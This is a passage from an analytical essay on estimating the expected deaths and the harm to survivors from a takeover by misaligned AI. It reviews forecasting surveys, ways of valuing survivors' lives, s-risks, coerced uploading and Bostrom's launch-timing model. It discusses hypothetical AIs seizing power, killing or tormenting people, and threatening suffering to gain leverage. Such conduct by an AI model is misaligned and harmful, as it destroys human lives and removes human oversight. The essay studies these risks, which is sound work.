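After the tournament, the institute asked some participants about extinction on the assumption that AGI arrives by 2070. The superforecasters' median probability of extinction by 2100 was 1%, up from 0.225% without the assumption, and the experts' was 6%, up from 2%. Calculating expected deaths from a takeover requires forecasts that assume a takeover happens. These forecasts are closer to that, but AGI could arrive without a takeover.

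### Which group to believe

The experts were not a random sample of their fields. Commenters on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* quoted figures from the full report showing that 42% of experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of superforecasters. The effective altruism movement takes extinction risks unusually seriously. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of superforecasters. One commenter suspected that the experts who signed up for months of debate about existential risks were unusually open to strange ideas.

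Participants who were better at predicting other people's answers gave lower estimates of the risk. This is only a weak reason to trust their estimates more, because Hadshar points out that superforecasters did better at this only because they were better at predicting one another. Superforecasters are a fairly small social group who often discuss forecasts together.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025 and finds that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall. This is useful evidence about forecasts two or three years ahead, but much weaker evidence about forecasts for 2100.

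### A study with more kinds of outcome

In April and May 2023 the institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters, to find out why they disagreed. The main question was how likely an "existential catastrophe" was by 2100, meaning extinction, or a collapse in which the population stayed below one million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. By the end, the concerned group's median estimate was 20% and the sceptics' was 0.12%.

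These numbers exclude a takeover that leaves billions of people alive in a working economy, and they also exclude most mass deaths. One sceptic, called Blake in the study, gave 0.2% for existential catastrophe but 1.5% for AI causing the deaths of at least 60% of humans within five years. Another participant raised their estimate from 0.1% to 0.3% after noticing that a collapse could count even if extinction came much later, then lowered it to 0.2% after working out that an economy that small implied about 85% of people dead.

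At a participant's suggestion, the organisers also asked about a longer list of outcomes. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, report these medians for 2100:

| Outcome | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Humans deliberately use AI to cause extinction | 0.5% | 0.03% |
| AI causes extinction intentionally | 12% | 0.02% |
| AI causes extinction by accident or as a side effect | 3% | 0.01% |
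| Population falls below half of its 2023 level, without extinction | 5% | 1% |
| Well-being is below 4 out of 10, mainly because people misuse AI | 2% | 4% |
| Well-being is below 4 out of 10, mainly because of AI itself | 1% | 2.5% |

The remaining options were better futures, worlds without widely used powerful AI, and "other".

Across the rows with mass deaths, the concerned group's expected deaths add up to 18–20% of humanity, or 1.4–1.6 billion people, and the sceptics' add up to 0.6–1.1%, or 45–85 million. The concerned group's expected deaths are 20 or 30 times the sceptics', but its probability of existential catastrophe is more than 160 times theirs. Almost all of the sceptics' expected deaths come from catastrophes with survivors, which the main question mostly left out.

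These sums are rough. Each respondent's probabilities should add up to 100%, but the medians for the full list add up to 92% for the concerned group and 78% for the sceptics. The population could also halve by 2100 partly because people have fewer children. The list has no category for catastrophes that kill a tenth or a quarter of humanity.

The two groups' forecasts were even closer over a thousand years. The concerned group gave a 40% chance, and the sceptics 30%, that at least one of the outcomes in the table would happen. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, who largely shared the concerned group's views, found its focus on extinction confusing. The commenter considered extinction perhaps a fifth as likely as extremely bad outcomes from AI in general.

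### Percentages, odds and vote shares

The institute also asked members of the public how likely human extinction is by 2100, and their estimates depended heavily on the answer format. People who answered in percentages gave a median of 5%. People who answered in the form "1 in X", after seeing examples such as the odds of a lightning strike, gave a median of 1 in 15 million. With eight billion people, the first estimate implies at least 400 million expected deaths and the second about 530.

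In a comment on the tournament's announcement, an employee of the institute expected a smaller effect among experts and superforecasters, because they know the subject or are used to small probabilities. That is plausible, but the difference in the public survey was a factor of 750,000. Another commenter pointed out that even a factor of a thousand would greatly change estimates of risk.

For its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel in 2025, the institute described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030, and asked what percentage of panellists would eventually say that each one best matched reality. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, a forum post from that November, objected that respondents had no option for little or no progress. Even in the slow scenario, AI could do about half of the freelance software jobs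 that take an experienced person eight hours. The critic feared that this would anchor people's answers. A co-author of the panel's report replied that "best matching" also covered slower progress, and that some people thought the slow scenario had already happened.

The critic's later objection is more relevant to estimates of deaths. The question asked what share of panellists would choose each scenario, but the institute reported the average answer for rapid progress, 23%, as a 23% chance of rapid progress. A forecast that a candidate will win 55% of the vote doesn't mean that the candidate has a 55% chance of winning. Similarly, somebody who is 51% sure that 30% of panellists will choose "slow" and somebody who is 99% sure of it would both answer 30%. The institute changed the wording of its report. The panel question wasn't about deaths, but a survey that asked what share of experts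 will consider AI catastrophic would have the same flaw.

### Extinction or disempowerment

The largest survey of AI researchers asked about two outcomes in one question. In autumn 2023 AI Impacts, a research organisation, got answers from 2,778 people who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. It asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of the species, and half of the respondents said 5% or more. Headlines reported this as a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*.

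An answer of 5% implies 400 million expected deaths if the respondent was thinking only of extinction, and none if they were thinking only of humans losing control peacefully. The answer doesn't show how much of the 5% they assigned to each. The word "similarly" doesn't help much, because some people consider any permanent loss of control as bad as extinction, while others would include only one that makes people miserable.

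Scientific American interviewed critics who had other complaints. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part, partly because some questions told respondents to assume that machines will eventually outperform humans at every task. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher, took part and regretted it because the survey didn't specify how AI would cause extinction. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, objected that AI Impacts had left out the main conferences on AI ethics. She also suspected that busy senior people were less likely to respond. About one in seven of the roughly 20,000 invited researchers did. Katja Grace, who led the survey, replied that it is still worth knowing whether most AI researchers see an existential risk. A better sample would help answer that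 question, but the results still wouldn't distinguish deaths from disempowerment.

The same problem affects a survey from February 2026, taken before the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for leaders and prominent thinkers in the field. The organisers asked attendees for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers, the median was 25%, the mean was 34%, and the range was 5% to 95%. If the median referred only to extinction, it would mean two billion expected deaths. One respondent put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they said might not make the future bad.

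Other comments show that respondents interpreted the question differently. One wouldn't call it disempowerment if people's considered preferences still had a major influence on the future, even with no present-day humans around. Another counted only futures in which humans have lost control and few or none of their values survive. A third thought full extinction would be fairly hard to cause, and based most of their probability on the wider effects of technology, such as nuclear war after a collapse of civilisation, which need not involve an AI takeover.

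The attendees also don't represent AI experts in general. People who think AI is safe, or that AGI is a century away, rarely become leaders in AI safety. One critic argued that the organisers had invited people partly for agreeing with a particular set of ideas, then given them memos by prominent proponents of those ideas before surveying them. An organiser accepted that this had some effect but thought it smaller than the critic suggested. The choice of whom to invite affects the 25% more directly than the memos do, because the memos mostly bear on the survey's questions about priorities.

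### A ladder of doom

In December 2025 a user of the Effective Altruism Forum ran a poll to find out what people mean by "doom". The user listed outcomes roughly from worst to best and asked for the mildest one that still counted as doom. The second column is inferred from the descriptions.

| Outcome | Deaths |
|---|---|
| Suffering catastrophe | Not specified |
| Human extinction | Everyone |
| AGI keeps about a thousand people in a space station forever | Nearly everyone |
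| AGI overheats Earth but saves about a thousand people in a bunker, and humans eventually repopulate it | Nearly everyone |
| AGI freezes people while Earth overheats and revives them later | Perhaps none |
| AGI causes a catastrophe that kills, say, 10% of people, and takes control | 800 million |
| The same catastrophe, but AGI doesn't take control | 800 million |
| AGI takes control bloodlessly and runs a surveillance state, but welfare rises rapidly | Almost none |
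| AGI takes control bloodlessly with a light touch, and welfare rises rapidly | Almost none |
| Nobody is worse off, some people become very rich, and humans keep control | None |
| Everyone is much better off but far less equal, and humans keep control | None |

The ladder combines deaths and control, so its order doesn't follow the death toll. Freezing everyone and reviving them ranks as worse than a catastrophe that kills 800 million people. The pollster expected some people to disagree with the order and invited them to explain why.

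In one poll of 21 people, about 80% did not count disempowerment as doom. Twelve people gave a probability of mass loss of life given AGI, and their median was 15%. The median for disempowerment without mass deaths was also 15%, but only five to seven people answered that question. The pollster gave 15% for mass loss of life and 60% for disempowerment without mass deaths, so their probability of doom depends heavily on whether disempowerment counts.

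Such small samples show very little. Even if the 21 had been a random sample of forum users, the true share who don't call disempowerment doom could be anywhere from about 60% to 92%. For the 12 answers on mass deaths, a 95% confidence interval for the median would run from the third-lowest answer to the third-highest. The respondents also weren't a random sample, because they noticed the poll and chose to answer it. The poll is better evidence that people use "doom" in different ways than of how common each use is.

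One reader objected that the intermediate outcomes were not worth asking about, arguing that once people are powerless, worthless to those in charge and in the way, they die. The pollster replied that the question was about what counts as doom, not what is likely. But if the reader is right, the distinction between disempowerment and extinction makes little practical difference, since disempowerment usually leads to extinction.

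### Deaths or dollars

A much larger recent study uses a better format but a less suitable scale. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, questioned 272 experts in three rounds between September and November 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which participants see each other's anonymous answers and reasons and can then revise their own. For each of 24 risks, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of severity over the next five years:

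- The bottom two levels were "negligible" and "minor".
- "Substantial" meant, for example, 1–99 casualties or a loss of $1 million to $100 million.
- "Severe" went up to a million deaths or a loss of $10 billion.
- "Catastrophic" meant more than a million deaths, a loss of more than $100 billion, or comparable damage to things like democracy and privacy.

Experts gave at least a 10% chance of catastrophe from each of 18 of the 24 AI risks if organisations and governments took no new measures. They put the chance for misaligned AI at about 17%, or 9% with practical and cost-effective safeguards. In the 2022 tournament, the medians for an AI catastrophe by 2030 were only 0.01% and 0.35%. But the tournament defined a catastrophe as about 800 million deaths or more, while a financial crash with no deaths would qualify in the study of 24 risks.

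The 17% is therefore almost useless for estimating expected deaths. Expected deaths would be about 170,000 if every such catastrophe killed just over a million people, nearly 1.4 billion if every one killed everybody, and zero if every one was purely financial. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the different kinds of harm may not be equivalent, and suggest that a permanent authoritarian regime may be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. They also warn that people who volunteer for such a study may be unusually worried. Each expert rated only the risks they knew about. The 24 probabilities cannot simply be added, because one catastrophe could belong to several categories.

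### Questions that would recover the whole distribution

Dividing 100 points among several levels is a good way to ask about deaths, provided that the levels contain nothing else. A survey that defined takeover, death and extinction in advance could ask:

1. How likely are misaligned AIs to seize effectively all power over Earth's civilisation by 2050?
2. If they do, what share of the people alive at the start will die because of it within ten years? Divide 100 points among: less than 0.1%, 0.1–1%, 1–10%, 10–50%, 50–90%, 90–99.9%, more than 99.9% but not everyone, and everyone.
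3. For each level that got any points, what is the average share of people who die?
4. How likely is the takeover to cause extinction within 300 years, including by a slow decline in births?
5. If there is no takeover by 2050, what share of people will AI kill by then? Divide 100 points among the same levels.
6. If people survive a takeover, how likely are they to live well, and how much say will they have over their lives?

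The third question matters most when someone puts many points on a wide level. If a respondent gave 40 points to "10–50%" without specifying an average, expected deaths would be uncertain by 16% of humanity, or 1.3 billion people. The question matters much less for someone who, like Levin, thinks intermediate tolls are unlikely. His three broad groups are therefore enough to limit expected deaths to between 29% and 38% of humanity.

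A random half of respondents should answer in percentages and the rest in odds, to show how much the format affects the results. Researchers should calculate expected deaths and the chance of extinction given takeover from each person's answers before taking any median or mean. Otherwise they could get a figure like the 18% for Anna, Ben and Carla, which none of the three would accept.

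## How to count survivors who lose control or are mistreated

A death toll leaves out harm to survivors. A takeover that kills half of humanity and torments the rest has the same death toll as one that kills half and leaves the rest in comfort, but most people would consider the first far worse. To account for this difference, we need some idea of what is likely to happen to survivors and a scale for comparing it with death.

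### What could happen to the survivors

In the mildest case, AIs run everything and people's lives keep getting better. MacAskill expects most people to feel fine about most kinds of disempowerment, but he gives no number. An online essay, *Nice-ish, smooth takeoff probably kills us in a few decades*, doubts that this would last. Even granting that the AIs are somewhat nice, that defences against rogue systems work and that Earth is a protected zone, its author expects most biological humans to die or die out within 10 to 80 years, or to become uploads whose consent is doubtful.

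The reason is natural selection among AIs. Digital minds are easy to copy and modify, and at least some of them will want to expand. Once all the resources in the Solar System are claimed, the minds that take the most will leave the most descendants, and any respect for slow, weak humans will be a handicap. This could happen quickly, because digital minds might experience hundreds or thousands of years in a single calendar year.

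The author is only moderately confident of this. The argument also assumes that no single AI or coalition is in charge. An AI that had won outright and kept its goals stable could stop its copies from competing, so survivors might live comfortably for longer under one victorious AI than under many competing ones.

A worse fate would be life in shelters or something like a zoo. Greenblatt expects at least some humans to be alive in the ordinary sense after most takeovers, but he doesn't estimate how many would be in shelters and how many on an intact Earth. *John Clark Levin's Shortform* counts a tiny remnant in zoo-like conditions as part of its 29% forecast for extinction, so it has no separate figure for that outcome. Soares thinks something like a zoo is the best humanity could hope for from a rogue superintelligence. In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, he and Yudkowsky compare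 survival to an unprecedented cure that saves a poisoned patient but leaves them paralysed from the neck down.

People in captivity could still live well. In the comments on his notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt says that giving humans a star after the first few decades would use far less than one part in 100 billion billion of all galactic resources. A bleak zoo would therefore mean that the AI didn't care how people lived, or wanted them to live that way. One commenter thought that outside parties who bargained for human survival might want "a pretty nice zoo" that also served some purpose of their own.

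The AI might also change people's minds by force. Greenblatt's 8% for AIs that want to kill or alter many people doesn't separate killing from altering. The reader who gave 10–15% for AIs caring even a little about humans thought that if some human-related goal survived in an AI that took over, the AI would simulate crude humans who praised its work around the clock. The reader put the chance of this at 99%, but admitted making up the number. Nobody has estimated the chance of milder changes, such as an AI making everyone slightly less inclined to object.

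The worst possibility is that an AI deliberately makes people suffer. If an AI wants a concession from some powerful party that cares about humans, it could threaten to hurt people, and it might have to carry out the threat to make later threats credible. Greenblatt considers this unlikely but gives no probability. The career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours gives a rough guess in *S-risks* for the broader category of outcomes worse than human extinction, putting their chance at "very low, much lower than risks of human extinction".

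### Is an upload a survivor?

Greenblatt counts people who agree to become uploads as alive, but a commenter on the Redwood Research notes questioned what agreement means when the AI controls the options. The AI might manoeuvre people into choosing between dying, living in a poor shelter, and becoming uploads with a standard of living a thousand times higher. The commenter expected most people to choose uploading after some thought, but called this "pretty ambiguous consent at best". The commenter also thought that most people with their present beliefs would call uploading death, or at least be unimpressed by arguments that it wasn't, though most might not call it death if they were fully informed. The commenter suggested polling the public, but nobody in the discussion did.

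Greenblatt agreed that the case was messy but said that counting such uploads as deaths would make little difference to his numbers. He thought an AI that wanted to keep people alive would probably do so because they wanted to live, and would therefore respect a strong wish not to be uploaded. He also thought that respecting this wish would take few extra resources, because moving everybody into shelters would delay the AI's expansion about as much as scanning everybody would.

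The commenter thought this kind of niceness was too specific to expect. A slightly nice AI might decide that it knew what people would want after a month's thought, and upload them without waiting. Aliens trading for our survival might care about our wishes no more than we care about those of trees. Uploads would also appeal to more buyers, because an AI could later rebuild the Solar System for any who wanted humans in their original setting.

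Counting uploads with doubtful consent as dead matters more if they make up a larger share of survivors. If a takeover kills 51% of people by Greenblatt's definition and a tenth of the survivors are such uploads, the toll rises to 56%. If half are, it rises to about 75%.

The dispute combines two questions, whether the person is still alive and whether the AI has wronged them. If an arsonist sets fire to a building and someone survives by jumping into a net, the jumper is alive and chose to jump, but the arsonist is still guilty. Similarly, a person could be glad to have become an upload instead of staying in a shelter, and still resent the AI for boiling the oceans and leaving them with that choice. It seems better to count this person as alive and to include the coercion when assessing how good their life is.

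That answer doesn't help with people who would never accept uploading. Another commenter pointed out that many religious people, who hope their souls will live on, would rather die than become an exhibit in an alien zoo. By Greenblatt's test, they have died if they would still object on reflection. But only the upload is left to reflect, and whether it is the same person is part of the dispute. So even if the upload says it is happy to be alive, that doesn't settle whether the person whose brain the AI scanned has died.

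A copy that the AI stores but never runs is easier to classify. One commenter thought that if an AI kept people paused in case it met aliens who valued them, they would be as good as dead, because such a meeting is very unlikely. Greenblatt agreed that a copy that never runs again is dead. But he expected that an AI with any motive to run its uploads would do so, because running some of them would take so few of its resources.

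So nobody can tell whether a stored person has died until it becomes clear whether the AI will run the copy. A forecaster can still give a probability, so that a person whose copy has a 1% chance of running again counts as 0.99 of an expected death. Soares raises cases that this doesn't cover, in which an AI sells several copies of the same person or a buyer distorts the copy's mind before running it. Two copies of one person don't make up for the death of somebody else, so a count of survivors should include each original person at most once.

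### How health economists value states worse than death

Health economists already compare bad lives with death when they decide which treatments are worth paying for. They use a scale on which full health is 1 and death is 0. The time trade-off method is one way to place an illness on this scale. An interviewer asks someone to choose between ten more years of life with the illness and a shorter life in full health, and varies the length of the shorter life until the person finds the two options equally good. If seven healthy years seem as good as ten years with the illness, the illness has a value of 7/10, or 0.7.

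Some people would rather die immediately than spend ten years in the worst states. In the original British version of the method, the interviewer gives them another choice. They can die now, or spend some time in the bad state and the rest of the ten years in full health. Suppose that someone finds death exactly as good as four years in the state followed by six healthy years. If v is the value of a year in the state, then

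4v + 6 = 0, so v = −1.5.

A negative value therefore means that time in the state cancels out good time elsewhere. At −1.5, each year in the state cancels out a year and a half of full health.

Someone who would accept at most three months in the state to get nine years and nine months of full health afterwards gives it a value of −39. Such extreme answers dominated the averages, so researchers rescaled the negative values to make −1 the lowest possible. In a newer version of the method, people imagine ten healthy years followed by ten years in the state, and say how many of the healthy years they would give up to avoid the bad ones. The lowest value is again −1, because people can give up at most ten years.

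In the worst state described by the widely used EQ-5D questionnaire, a person is confined to bed, unable to wash or carry on usual activities, in extreme pain, and extremely anxious or depressed. Interviews with about 3,000 people in Britain in the 1990s gave this state an average value of −0.594. A later study in England used a revised questionnaire and a newer method, and gave its worst state a value of −0.285. Both values are below zero, which means that people on average considered the state worse than death, but the first is about twice as far below.

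Applying this scale to an AI takeover takes it well beyond what the interviews covered. Respondents imagined ten years of illness in a society that otherwise works. They weren't asked to imagine that the illness lasts a lifetime, that most of humanity has died, or that whoever controls their lives wants them to suffer. They were also mostly healthy people guessing what illness would be like, and patients tend to rate their own conditions higher than the public does. Most importantly, the floor of −1 is set by the method, so it isn't evidence of how bad a life can be.

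### Counting survivors as fractions of a death

With those warnings, the scale can still show how much the treatment of survivors might matter. The measure here is an illustration and not one that Greenblatt or any other forecaster has proposed. Let q be the quality of a survivor's remaining life, where 1 is a normal life and 0 is as bad as death. That survivor counts as 1 − q of a death. If d is the death share and q is the average among survivors, the total in equivalent deaths per person now alive is

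d + (1 − d)(1 − q).

With Greenblatt's figure of 51% killed, the total loss is 0.51 + 0.49(1 − q), where q is the fraction of their lives' value that survivors keep. If survivors lose a fifth of that value, the total is 0.61. In a population of eight billion, the survivors' loss is equivalent to about 800 million deaths, on top of the four billion actual ones.

The formula simplifies to 1 − (1 − d)q. Extinction scores 1 because there are no survivors. So a takeover with survivors is worse than extinction on this measure whenever their average quality of life is below zero, however many people survive. The table shows this for a 20% death share and for Greenblatt's and Levin's death shares.

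| Average quality of survivors' lives | 20% die | 51% die | 89% die |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (normal) | 0.20 | 0.51 | 0.89 |
| 0.8 | 0.36 | 0.61 | 0.91 |
| 0 (as bad as death) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| −0.5 | 1.40 | About 1.25 | 1.06 |

In the last row, the takeover that kills the fewest people is the worst, because it leaves the most people in misery. This follows from saying that their lives are worse than death, which is a good reason to be careful about saying so. People in terrible conditions often want to go on living, sometimes because they hope that things will improve. Extinction would end that hope and prevent any future generations, which the measure leaves out. A negative q is easiest to defend if the suffering is extreme, the survivors would rather be dead, and nobody will ever rescue them.

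An average can also hide a small group whose treatment decides the result. Suppose 98% of survivors have a quality of 0.8 and an AI torments the other 2%. If torment has a value of −1, the lowest the rescaled method allows, the total rises only from 0.61 to 0.63. If it has a value of −39, the total is 1.00, the same as for extinction. The 2% is invented, and no survey or experiment shows which of the two values is closer to the truth.

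An AI that wanted people to suffer might make this worse by keeping them alive far beyond a normal lifespan. Someone with forty years left who instead spends 4,000 years at −0.5 loses the equivalent of 2,000 good years, or fifty times the life they would have had, so q is −50. If this happened to every survivor, the total would be 25.5.

An AI that cured most diseases might instead raise q above 1. With 51% dead and q at 1.2, the total falls to 0.41. If q were a little over 2, the takeover would count as no loss. Anyone who thinks that benefits to survivors can't make up for killing four billion people should cap q at 1.

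Greenblatt's broad definition of death can also understate the harm. The 51% may already include people whom an AI has altered or uploaded against their wishes, and each counts as exactly one death even if their fate is much worse. If four of the 51 percentage points were people with a q of −1, each of them should count as two deaths, and the total would be 0.04 higher.

### Suffering on an astronomical scale

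Some researchers worry much less about people alive today than about beings who don't exist yet. They are concerned with s-risks, short for suffering risks, which the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016) defines as events that would cause suffering "in cosmically significant amounts". Even the torment of eight billion people would probably be too small to qualify. Human extinction wouldn't rule out an s-risk, since an AI that had killed everyone could still fill other planets with suffering minds.

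DiGiovanni's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* distinguishes three kinds of s-risk. In incidental s-risks, suffering is a side effect. For instance, an AI might run vast numbers of digital workers, or simulate evolution in such detail that the simulated animals feel pain. Factory farming is probably the closest precedent, since people now kill about 70 billion land animals a year for food, mostly without wanting them to suffer. Agential s-risks involve deliberate harm, and could come from sadistic rulers, AIs that learn vengefulness in training, or conflicts in which AIs hurt each other's dependants to gain an advantage. Natural s-risks involve suffering that nobody causes, such as that of wild animals on other planets.

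An AI could also end up trying to cause suffering because its developers had nearly succeeded in aligning it. Most possible goals have nothing to do with suffering, so an AI with a random goal would have no particular reason to cause it. An AI trained to prevent suffering would have a detailed concept of it, and a small error could make the AI try to cause it instead. DiGiovanni's example is a language model that OpenAI was training to avoid text that people rated badly. Because of a bug, the model learned to produce as much of that text as possible.

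The case for making s-risks the top priority starts from the number of beings who might exist. Suppose there is a one-in-a-million chance of a future in which 10²⁰ minds live in agony. The expected number of victims is 10¹⁴, over ten thousand times the number of people now alive. Both figures are invented, but the conclusion holds even if either changes a lot. DiGiovanni adds the premises that preventing intense suffering is among our most important duties, and that the best way to do it is to avoid the worst outcomes rather than make typical ones slightly better. Some people accept the first of these because they think no amount of happiness can justify extreme suffering. Others accept it because they think creating a miserable life is bad but creating a happy one is at best neutral.

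One reply is that s-risks are too unlikely. Few agents want suffering for its own sake, and 80,000 Hours notes that agents generally seek happiness and avoid suffering. DiGiovanni accepts that there is no direct evidence for s-risks and that the worst of them seem much less likely than human extinction. But the argument multiplies their probability by 10²⁰. To defeat it, one would have to show that the probability is low enough to offset that factor, or reject this way of reasoning about tiny chances of enormous outcomes.

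The more effective reply is that the same multiplication works for happiness. If a future with 10²⁰ happy minds is a thousand times as likely as one with 10²⁰ miserable minds, someone who gives equal weight to happiness and suffering should expect the future to be very good. Reversing this would require giving suffering more than a thousand times as much weight as happiness. So the argument that s-risks should dominate depends mostly on giving suffering far more weight, or on thinking that terrible futures are nearly as likely as wonderful ones. Nobody has a reliable figure for how much more likely the wonderful ones are, and 80,000 Hours estimates that fewer than 50 people in the world work explicitly on s-risks.

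Supporters of s-risk work make a more modest argument that doesn't depend on the asymmetry. Extreme suffering is bad on nearly every moral view, while views about what makes a future good differ widely, so reducing s-risks is a fairly safe choice for someone unsure which view is right. *Addressing challenges for s-risk reduction* makes a similar point, but also warns that preventing extinction without improving the future could seem risky to people who put suffering first, because it creates more chances for a disastrous outcome.

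People who put suffering first don't always favour human control either. Vinding's *Thoughts on AI pause* reports that Brian Tomasik, a longtime writer on s-risks, gives only a 52% probability that AGI under human control would lead to less suffering than uncontrolled AGI. Humans might care more about suffering than a misaligned AI would, but they might also create far more minds that can suffer, and they have a poor record with animals.

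### Is losing control bad in itself?

Suppose now that AIs take over without killing anyone, everybody's life improves, and the improvement is certain to last. Leaving people in charge would no longer protect them from anything. If there is still something wrong with the takeover, it must be the loss of control itself. (The effect on the value of the very long-run future is a separate matter.)

The best case for caring about control comes from a long tradition in political philosophy. Philip Pettit, one of its modern defenders, argues that people are free only if nobody has the power to interfere in their lives at will. A slave with a kind master is still a slave, because the slave lives well only as long as the master chooses. Humans under a benevolent AI would be in the same position, even if the AI never changed its mind. Many people have cared enough about this kind of freedom to take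 risks for it. The newspaper that Kwame Nkrumah founded in the Gold Coast, now Ghana, had the motto "We prefer self-government with danger to servitude in tranquillity."

The history of independence movements is weaker evidence than it seems that people value self-government for its own sake. Colonial governments usually treated their subjects badly, so people who fought for independence were often fighting for better lives as well as for self-government. Hardly anyone has had to choose between governing themselves and living under a ruler who reliably made them healthier, richer and safer.

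The best argument on the other side is that most individuals have almost no control to lose. One voter in a country of 50 million has a negligible effect on national policy and even less on humanity's future. One attendee who took the February 2026 summit survey asked how much control most people have today even over their own time. If an AI left people free to choose their work, friends and beliefs, nearly everyone could have as much say over their own life as before, and perhaps more. People also leave important decisions to judges and central banks without feeling they have lost something precious.

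The comparison with judges and central banks isn't quite fair, since voters can eventually change the laws that give those institutions their power, and nobody could do the same after a takeover. But being able to change things matters mostly because people might one day want to, and the thought experiment assumes that the AI would already be giving them good lives. Someone who still objects must think that people should decide their collective future themselves, even if an AI would decide better. Plenty of people think this about their own lives, and would refuse to let a wiser person make all their decisions.

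The time trade-off method is a rough way to measure how much losing control matters to survivors. Suppose someone with forty years left would give up two of them to live in a world that humans still run. For this person, losing control is as bad as losing 2/40, or 5%, of their remaining life. If everyone felt the same and their lives were otherwise unchanged, q would be 0.95, and a takeover that killed nobody would count as 400 million equivalent deaths. If nobody would give up any time, it would count as zero.

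The surveys of AI researchers and forecasters don't include this question, and the answers might be hard to interpret. People who said "two years" might be worried that the AI would turn on them, even if the interviewer told them to assume it wouldn't. They might also give up much more to let their grandchildren live in a world that humans run, which a question about their own lifespan would not measure.

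## Weighing outcomes by the lives of people now alive

A death toll counts a child and someone with a month to live equally. It also leaves out that everyone now alive will die eventually, unless medicine changes drastically. A catastrophe brings those deaths forward, so another way to measure the harm is to count the years of life lost. By that measure, the death of a child with 70 years left is as bad as the deaths of 14 people with five years left.

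If eight billion people have an average of 40 years left, extinction today would take 320 billion years of life. Counting years instead of deaths hardly changes the comparison between two takeovers that kill people at random. It matters much more when deciding whether to build superintelligence at all, because a superintelligence that didn't kill people might greatly extend their lives.

People who count years in this way often take a person-affecting view, under which only effects on people who will exist anyway matter. The loss of future generations is then not a loss in itself. The view doesn't require counting years, since existing people may also care about what happens to their children or to humanity.

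### Bostrom's limit of 97%

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the person-affecting view to consider when to launch superintelligence. He compares the launch to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, and points out that 170,000 people already die every day.

His simplest model has two options, launching now or never launching. Without superintelligence, he assumes, people have 40 years left on average. With it, medicine would keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year, which gives an average of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch immediately kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

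(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, so x < 1 − 40/1,400 = 97%.

If superintelligence would add only 20 years, for a total of 60, the limit is 1 − 40/60 = 33%.

The general formula is

x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁)/(q₁ × m₀),

where m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, and q₀ and q₁ are the quality of a year of life before and after. With a constant death rate m, the average remaining life is 1/m, so m₁/m₀ is just the old life expectancy divided by the new one. If life after the launch were twice as good, the limits would rise to 98.6% and 67%.

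These limits apply only to a choice between now and never. Someone who could halve the risk by waiting a year should usually wait, even if the present risk is far below 97%.

### How long to wait

Bostrom's next model assumes that safety research removes a fixed share of the remaining risk every year. Let p be the current chance of catastrophe and r the rate at which it falls. If the risk falls by 10% a year, r is −ln(0.9), or 0.105. Measured per person and per year of waiting,

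- the fall in risk is worth p × r × 1,400 years
- living through the wait is worth one year
- deaths during the wait lose m₀ × (1 − p) × 1,400 years, because everyone who dies misses a 1 − p chance of a very long life.

It is best to launch when the gains no longer exceed the loss, which happens when

p = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r).

With a 10% yearly reduction, this is 0.0243/0.130, or 19%. Someone who starts with a 20% risk should therefore wait only eight months. The table gives more of Bostrom's results, assuming no discounting and no change in the quality of life.

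| Yearly reduction in risk | Wait if the risk is 20% | Wait if it is 50% | Wait if it is 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | 14 years |
| 10% | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Waits are short when research is very fast, because the risk soon becomes small, and often when it is very slow, because waiting achieves little. (A commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* found a mistake in the fuller version of this table. With a 95% risk and a 1% yearly reduction, the wait should be 31 years, not 14.)

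These waits are probably too short even if all of Bostrom's values are right. They assume a constant death rate of one in 40 a year, which would kill 200 million people in the first year. The actual figure is 170,000 deaths a day, or 62 million a year, which is 0.8% of the population. The rate would rise as the people now alive got older, but it would take decades to reach 2.5%. Using 0.8% in the launch condition lowers the acceptable risk from 19% to 6%. Someone who starts with a 20% risk should then wait about 11 years instead of eight months, or slightly less after allowing for ageing. The 97% limit isn't affected, because it depends only on the average of 40 years.

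Bostrom also considers a pause after developers have built AGI but before they deploy it widely. He expects safety research to speed up at that point, because researchers could study the real system. In his scenarios, the risk falls at a yearly rate of 70% for about four months, then 25% for a year, and more slowly after that. The first 16 months would remove nearly half the risk. If the risk starts at 50%, the best pause is between four months and four years, depending on the scenario.

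If developers could also shorten the period before AGI, they should often do so, to reach the fast phase of safety research sooner. Bostrom summarises this advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". It depends heavily on how much safety research speeds up in that phase, and his figures for this are assumptions. If AGI turned out to be no easier to make safe than earlier systems, there would be less reason to hurry towards it.

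### Impatience and diminishing returns

Many people care less about a year of life in the distant future than about next year. If they discount future years at 3% a year, a 40-year life expectancy is worth about 18 years and a 1,400-year life expectancy is worth about 33. The longer life is then 1.8 times as good instead of 35 times, and the highest acceptable risk for a now-or-never launch falls from 97% to 44%.

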